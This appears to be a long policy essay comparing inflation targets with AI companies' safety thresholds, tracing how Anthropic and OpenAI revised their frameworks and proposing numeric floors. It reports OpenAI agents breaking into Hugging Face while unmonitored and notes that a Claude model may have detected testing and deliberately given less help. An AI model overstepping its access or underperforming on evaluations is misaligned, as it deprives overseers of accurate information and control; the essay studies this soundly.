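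So far the American data do not support this. In September, after more than five years of misses, longer-term expectations in both surveys and financial markets were still consistent with 2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Beckworth infers that the Federal Reserve could still bring inflation down with a few more rate rises and without much economic harm. He may be too optimistic about the harm, and expectations that have held for six years could still drift from 2% in the seventh. But anyone who wants to raise the target on the grounds that people have stopped believing in it needs some evidence for that claim.

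The reply also conflates two kinds of failure, being unable to reach a target and choosing not to. A central bank that wants to raise inflation may be unable to do so once its interest rate is near zero. *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (Croaking Cassandra, 2016), a post about New Zealand's experience, made this point against economists who wanted targets of 4% or 5%, since most central banks had little room left to cut rates and were already struggling to reach 2%. A bank that wants to lower inflation can always raise rates further. The Federal Reserve can reach 2%, but Ackman objects that doing so would do too much economic harm. That may be true, but a bank under the temptation described by Barro and Gordon would give the same excuse, so the public has reason to be suspicious of it.

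New Zealand in 1996 is the best counterexample to Beckworth and Bessent. The government raised the ceiling when inflation had been a few tenths of a point above it for about a year, and long-run expectations hardly moved. But that miss was smaller and shorter than America's, where inflation is 1.6 points too high after nearly six years. New Zealand's bank had also just brought inflation down from above 10%, so people had recent proof that it would accept the economic hardship of doing so.

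Who made the change probably also mattered. In New Zealand, a newly elected government rewrote a contract that the bank then had to carry out. In Britain and South Africa, too, a minister announces the target. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2% target, and would itself be replacing a number it had failed to meet. McDermott and Williams concede that so many changes in New Zealand were "less than ideal", because they could undermine public faith in the target. They defend the changes by arguing that most formalized what the bank had already learned to do, and that voters had a say through their governments. The Federal Reserve could make the first argument but not really the second.

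A central bank can admit that 2% is out of reach for now without giving up the target. Kristin Forbes, an economist who used to help set British interest rates, suggests that after a long miss a central bank should say fairly clearly when it expects to be back on target. Moss reports that the Bank of England has signalled a return to 2% over three years. A deadline gives the bank room for a slow, less painful return and lets people see whether it is on schedule.

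The Federal Reserve has published something close to a timetable for returning inflation to 2%, without promising to keep it. In June 2026 its committee's median forecast was 3.6% inflation that year and 2.3% in 2027, and a reporter pointed out to Warsh that most members did not expect to reach 2% until 2028. Warsh said his colleagues had filled in their projections with pencils, "those kinds with the big erasers", and he declined to submit a forecast of his own.

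## How AI thresholds are written in company frameworks and law

Most AI thresholds are written descriptions of what a model can do, so people have to judge whether a particular model fits them, whereas an inflation target is a number tied to a published index. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds, and tried to turn that wording into numbers that outsiders could check. Their progress differed across cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research.

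### What the companies have written

The table gives the main wording from Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 2025), with two smaller developers for comparison.

| Threshold | Wording or value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Words |
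| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Words |
| OpenAI High, biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Words |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Words |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Words, with an early trigger |
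| OpenAI Critical, AI self-improvement | A generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, "sustainably for several months" | Number, with the duration in words |
| Anthropic, automated research | "double the rate of progress" | Number |
| xAI, harmful requests | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Number |
| Magic, coding ability | 50% on a coding benchmark | Number, as an early trigger |

None of these is a range, and none has a tolerance band.

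Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has some numbers in its footnotes. The weapons must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team using the model might have millions of dollars, and the experts the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. The footnotes also suggest comparing what such a team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one and find only a small increase in danger every time.

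OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. For biology, OpenAI compares a model's capability with the tools available in 2021.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its levels for biology and cyber describe the harm that results, whereas OpenAI's describe what the model can do. A model might therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers could get access to it.

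Words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave room for honest people to disagree. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even its lower biological threshold. The next month it rewrote the upper threshold because the old wording, read literally, covered many existing models.

### Acting on doubt

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks requires a model to find and exploit unknown security flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The framework does not define "many", but OpenAI has acted on the threshold without a definition. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the level.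 It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Astra was one reason, and another was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

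OpenAI therefore began to act 25 days before it was sure. "Cannot rule out" works as an early trigger because the developer adds safeguards while the evidence is still ambiguous. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 the same way for biology in 2025, and Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4. But nobody outside the company can calculate in advance when this trigger will apply, because a cautious developer with weak tests can rule out much less than an overconfident one.

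Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin in the sense used here, although the framework gives no general rule for how wide it should be.

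Two other developers have used benchmark scores. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to start full testing for dangerous abilities once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, set two limits: a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on forbidden subjects, and should lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. Anyone with access to the tests can check such limits, but xAI's limits measure how a model behaves, not how dangerous it would be if someone removed its safeguards. The MASK limit is also very weak, despite being exact, because a model that lies in 49% of cases would meet it.

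### The numbers in law

Lawmakers have been readier than companies to use numbers, mostly to decide which models and harms a law covers.

| Law or code | Number | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Which models count as frontier models |
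| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Which harms count as catastrophic |
| EU Code of Practice | None; each developer sets its own measurable tiers | Whether a model's risk is acceptable |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

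California's SB 53 gives precise figures for the size of a harm but not for its probability, and a complete risk threshold would need both. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to harm on that scale. A one-in-ten chance of killing 51 people surely qualifies and a one-in-a-billion chance surely doesn't, but the law sets no cutoff between them.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a limit with an early trigger. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, for tests that understate a model's abilities, and for people who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't set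 the size of this margin, so developers with very different margins can both comply.

### Why compute is exact but a poor guide to danger

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens needs 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is just over, although the extra trillion tokens are unlikely to make the model dangerous.

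The same number of operations also produces a more capable model each year. Anthropic's policy includes an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient annually. At that rate, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁵ model with a ninth of the computation, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the legal threshold stayed at the same number, increasingly capable models would fall below it.

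Training compute also excludes the computation done when people use the model. Folkerts and colleagues tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to Anterola and colleagues, performance improved by up to 59% when the models could use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement came from using more tokens per attempt, so a count of training operations would not reflect it.

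These faults are tolerable if the threshold only determines who has to do further tests, because the developer of a harmless model above it loses only some time and money. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because the Commission can designate it only after someone has noticed the danger. A developer that wants to avoid the rules can also stop just short of the threshold, as a lax central bank can aim just inside the edge of its band.

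In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure closer to ability than compute is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better algorithms lower perplexity even if compute stays the same. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason.

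Perplexity is also an imperfect threshold. It depends on the text the model has to predict, so developers would need to use the same text to get comparable results. It also describes a model before reinforcement learning and other later training, which can make the model much more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, but does not give a value for the first. In a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but no developer can breach the threshold until OpenAI names a value.

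### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Company frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

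These grades measure documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The standard is demanding for a young field, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that scoring involves judgment. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because it accepts some level of risk whenever it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders can't examine that level, or notice if the company later raises it.

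The Federal Reserve managed without a published inflation target in the 1990s, but everyone could see the inflation rate each month and judge the bank by it. An AI developer with no stated tolerance usually also controls the tests, so outsiders have neither a target nor an independent measurement to judge it by.

California's SB 53 may make this worse. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It would be clear if a developer broke a promise to act at a score of 50%, but the developer could always argue that it had kept a promise to act on "significant" ability. The fine therefore gives developers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

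Some of the vagueness, however, comes from a lack of knowledge. The twelve companies' best practices combined would score 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies could copy better governance from one another now, but none has worked out how to do most of the risk analysis.

### A provisional number for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to fill part of that gap. For misuse of AI, they begin with the expected harm from each type of attack:

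expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. They add up the harm from all types of attack, once with AI and once without, and take the difference between the two totals.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm from each success. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for ten types of attack is $67.9 billion if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, but it depends heavily on who has access.

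| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They scaled everything to an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, though plausible values range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figure for the effect of vetting users is a guess with no source. The calculation also counts only additional attacks. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, the $12 billion would become $32 billion. But defenders use AI too, and if that cancelled 75% of the added harm from the simpler attacks,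 the total would fall to about $31 billion.

The estimate for public access is still far above $1 billion under all these assumptions. Anterola and colleagues use that figure as a rough reference because it appears in SB 53, although the law refers to a single incident and they add up a whole year. It is not yet feasible to set a dollar threshold precise enough to separate one release plan from another.

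Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum threshold, or floor, on a test. A model crosses the floor if it completes the whole 32-step network attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. No model had done so before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. In a later evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. They chose "at least once" because a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%.

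Anterola and colleagues also require the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, so that the verdict does not depend on one lucky attempt. With the method they name, this requirement adds nothing, because a single success puts the bound above zero. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the floor in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30, so a developer can make the floor harder to cross by running fewer attempts, unless someone else fixes the number. Anterola and colleagues want developers to fix it in advance but do not propose a figure.

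Even so, a shared test would have made a difference in April. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview had a better result, but this triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 doesn't have one either. The floor would have applied to both models.

It would also have gone out of date quickly. By September OpenAI had put Astra at its Critical level, far beyond the point at which a model first completes the test. Anterola and colleagues describe higher steps for models that find unknown flaws by themselves or break into well-defended systems, but define these steps less exactly. A precise number for cyberattacks is feasible today if someone keeps replacing the test.

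### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties, but there is almost no data to put into the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these figures, but they have no record of past attacks with which to correct their estimates.

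Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Models already help a great deal with planning, but much less with physical work such as obtaining and spreading the agent. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 0.1% chance of completing everything after it. The overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000. A model that guarantees a workable plan doubles that to 1 in 1,000, but the attack will still almost certainly fail. If a threshold depends on whether the model "significantly" helps, it is unclear whether to judge by the doubling or by the low overall chance.

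Anthropic has used a relative number as a warning sign. Its trials compare the scores of people who write laboratory protocols with and without a model's help, and it decided in advance that a doubling would matter. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

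Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological floor would require but do not set one. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and their uncertainty. The floor would apply, and the developer would have to act, if the improvement was concentrated in the physical stages and the 90th percentile of the results showed more than, say, a doubling of the overall chance of success. In that case, there would be more than a 10% chance that the model at least doubled it.

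This limit has an early trigger, with a wider margin when experts are less certain. If they are very unsure, a best guess of 1.5 could be enough to cross the floor, but if they are confident, the best guess could come close to 2 before crossing it. A developer would have a reason to improve its tests, because better evidence could let it avoid unnecessary safeguards. But the expert estimates needed for the floor do not exist yet, so any biological number published today would be false precision.

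### A floor for the pace of research

Nobody can list all the ways in which automated AI research might cause harm, so for this risk Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of expected harm. They start from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress in one year, a gain of twelve months. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If "several" means three, that is fifteen months' progress in three months, also a gain of twelve. Google DeepMind's wording, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", fits either. Anterola and colleagues propose five times the earlier trend for at least three months as a floor for all three companies.

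The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a pace of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, based on just two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. The newer pace is 2.7 times the earlier one, well short of 5 times.

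Of the three areas, this one is the easiest to set a number for today, because the index exists and anyone can do the division. The resulting figure shows that progress has sped up, but it can't show whether AI caused the increase. It also lags, since a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research.

The proposed number is lenient, however. The thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI are equivalent only if the first lasts exactly a year and the second exactly three months. A developer that worked at four times its old pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, without crossing the floor. Counting the extra progress directly would avoid this problem. By that measure, Anthropic had gained about seven months in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, more than half of the 12 months that its threshold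 implies.

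## How AI thresholds have been revised since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and eight more by July 2026, about one every four months. New Zealand's government and central bank signed 13 inflation contracts in 28 years. AI changes much faster than inflation does, so frequent revision isn't suspicious in itself. Anyone who wrote thresholds in 2023 had to guess about models that nobody had built yet, and some of those guesses were bound to be wrong.

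A limit can also *erode*, losing force through small revisions, exceptions and generous readings without anyone openly abandoning it. From outside, erosion can look just like learning, because in both cases a company replaces a rule with one it says is better.

### How to tell erosion from learning

The direction of a change is the easiest thing to check. A company that is learning should sometimes find that a rule was too lax, so a long run of changes that only loosen the rules is a bad sign. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, the chance of six loosenings in a row would be 1 in 64. But a company that started with very cautious guesses would have honest reasons to loosen its rules more often than it tightened them.

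The timing of a revision matters because a company gains most from loosening a rule when one of its models is about to cross the threshold. Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for not changing the Federal Reserve's target while inflation is above it. However, an honest company might also revise a rule when a model nears the threshold, because that is when staff first have to apply it in practice and discover its faults. Tightening the rule at that point is better evidence of good faith, because the company gives something up by doing so.

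A change to a threshold is easier to judge if the company said beforehand what would justify it. For example, a developer could write that it will drop a test if the test stops distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, and outsiders could later check whether that had happened. A reason first given alongside the change may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have found a different reason if that one hadn't been available.

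Who approves the change also matters. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. But neither the Trust nor anyone outside the company can veto a revision, whereas in New Zealand a minister had to sign changes to the inflation target.

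### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, the third of which, ASL-3, adds stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required ASL-3.

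Anthropic also dropped a numerical safety margin. It had been testing models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It kept a sixfold buffer between the point where warning signs appear and the point where a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model is just short of showing the warning signs at 1 unit of effective compute. The next test comes at 4 units, and the model becomes dangerous no earlier than 6, so the company sees the warning signs in time. With only a threefold buffer, the model could become dangerous between tests.

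Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much a model might still improve. It said that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to show how large the buffer should be. That is probably true, but uncertainty about its size is as much a reason to widen the buffer as to stop specifying it. In the same revision, Anthropic extended the time allowed between tests for improvements made after training, from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve the tests.

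Other changes in that revision were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required itself to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This left outsiders without a fixed test to check, but doubt about a model now weighed in favour of more safeguards.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Taken literally, that promise would have required Anthropic to have the next level's tests defined two months later, when it released its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded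 its safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

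Anthropic argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that they are more likely to bypass the filters by tricking the model than by stealing it. Few employees could steal it anyway. The argument has a gap, because an employee needs to steal a model only once, and anyone could then use a copy posted online.

Anthropic loosened the rule just before it applied and gave its reason at the same time. The change would look worst if Anthropic could not have met the old standard by 22 May, but outsiders can't check whether it could. But Anthropic did activate the safeguards without being sure that Opus 4 needed them, when a company looking for excuses could have cited that uncertainty as a reason not to.

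### The zone of ambiguity in biology

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

A test becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it. Suppose that every dangerous model passes, and that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises that chance to 71%. If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 22%. A fail would still be reassuring, but the newest models rarely fail.

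Anthropic supported an extensive trial of laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Wording the threshold more precisely would not resolve this uncertainty, which is about what the model can do.

The zone of ambiguity is an interval, though nobody chose it. Anthropic treats it as a safety margin, but a developer that waited for proof of danger would be treating it as a tolerance band.

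Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Ambiguous results were enough to justify its own precautions, but they were weak evidence that others should take precautions too.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI explains that the company had to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

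Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models have contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival has not contained the risk, which is when a company would be most tempted not to pause.

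Anthropic mainly argues that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also doubts that any company could provide the highest levels of protection alone. It cites a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

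Anthropic also found it "overly rigid" to list the exact controls that future models would need. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. This is reasonable when nobody knows which controls will work, although a list is easier to check than an argument. But a company could replace the list with an argument and still promise to pause if the argument failed, so the case for dropping that promise has to depend on competition, not on the rigidity of the lists.

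The case against version 3.0 is that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause just as that commitment began to constrain it. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", whose requirements it expected to be very hard to meet alone. Zinner reports that less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example likewise abandoned its promise once keeping it would do harm.

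Anthropic's own account of what worked supports this criticism. Anthropic says that having to meet ASL-3 made it develop better filters, because the policy required safeguards before a model could be released. If that is right, removing the requirement for later levels also removes some of the pressure to develop safeguards for those levels. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, has not yet arisen.

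Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote its first policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place, and that it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the difficulty of acting alone as a reason in 2026. But it also means that Anthropic promised to pause while suspecting that it might one day have no way to avoid pausing.

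Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company no longer expects to keep is worse than none, because others may rely on it. GovAI worries that other developers may respond by weakening their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about the limits of what one company can do. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would also have found such a change much harder to notice.

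In version 3.0, Anthropic openly gave up a commitment and explained why, so the change was not really erosion. The narrower security standard of May 2025 was closer to erosion. But openness doesn't fully protect credibility. People who saw Anthropic drop one demanding promise have reason to doubt the next, even if they agree with its reasons. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in situations its promises don't cover, but it didn't commit to doing so.

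In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had different models and safeguards, and Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were adequate, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused under its old policy.

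### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI has kept its general rule but added an exception. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

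Because OpenAI stated the exception in advance, nobody can accuse it of inventing the reason when it uses it. The requirement to announce any use also makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards unnoticed. But the exception lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards that rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. If another rival then released a model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3.

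The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Several developers could each honestly conclude that their own adjustment adds little to a danger others have already created, even if the adjustments together add a lot. Anthropic's fear that the weakest developers would set the pace therefore also applies to this exception.

### OpenAI rewrites its framework at the Critical level

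OpenAI's 2025 framework did not define safeguards for the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The framework was nearly sixteen months old when OpenAI issued its August 2026 warning about Astra.

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one.

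OpenAI tightened its rules despite the expense. It began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, use tools. This monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI underestimated that model.

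The written rule lagged behind OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had paused a good deal of work while it was unsure about Astra, but once it had publicly classed the model as Critical, it did not halt development to define the safeguards.

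Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, mentioned a new version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage from research to public release, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before its first Critical model, but any update has come after that model.

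OpenAI's conduct became stricter, and the company had said in advance that the framework would need updating, so this was not the usual kind of erosion. But outsiders can hold OpenAI to a written rule more easily than to its current practice. Until OpenAI adds the August requirements to the framework, it can relax them without revising the framework.

The approval process offers limited reassurance. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

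### Where Anthropic's rules became stricter

Anthropic has tightened its policy as well as loosened it. The table leaves aside the changes to its automated research threshold.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replication threshold, sixfold buffer, time between tests | New threshold for AI research; company must argue that a model is far from each threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests early | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
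| 2.2, May 2025 | Security against insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons covers fewer models | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Company must disclose when it redacts the public version |

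Some changes were stricter and others looser, so the record does not clearly point to erosion. But the stricter changes have shifted from substance to procedure. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic expanded the set of dangers that would require it to act. In 2026, the stricter changes in the table concern what it reports and who reviews it, while the most important loosening concerns when it has to stop.

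Better reporting can still restrain a company. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a power it can use without management's agreement. If Anthropic justifies a risky decision mainly by citing risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. However, a published explanation doesn't prevent the conduct it explains, as the Bank of England's letters about high inflation show.

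Version 3.0 also added a list of public safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting a goal early does not show whether it would weaken one it couldn't reach. It keeps the original wording of completed and substantially changed goals on a public page, so outsiders will be able to see what it does with a goal it is about to miss.

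## A numerical AI threshold in use: Anthropic's doubling test

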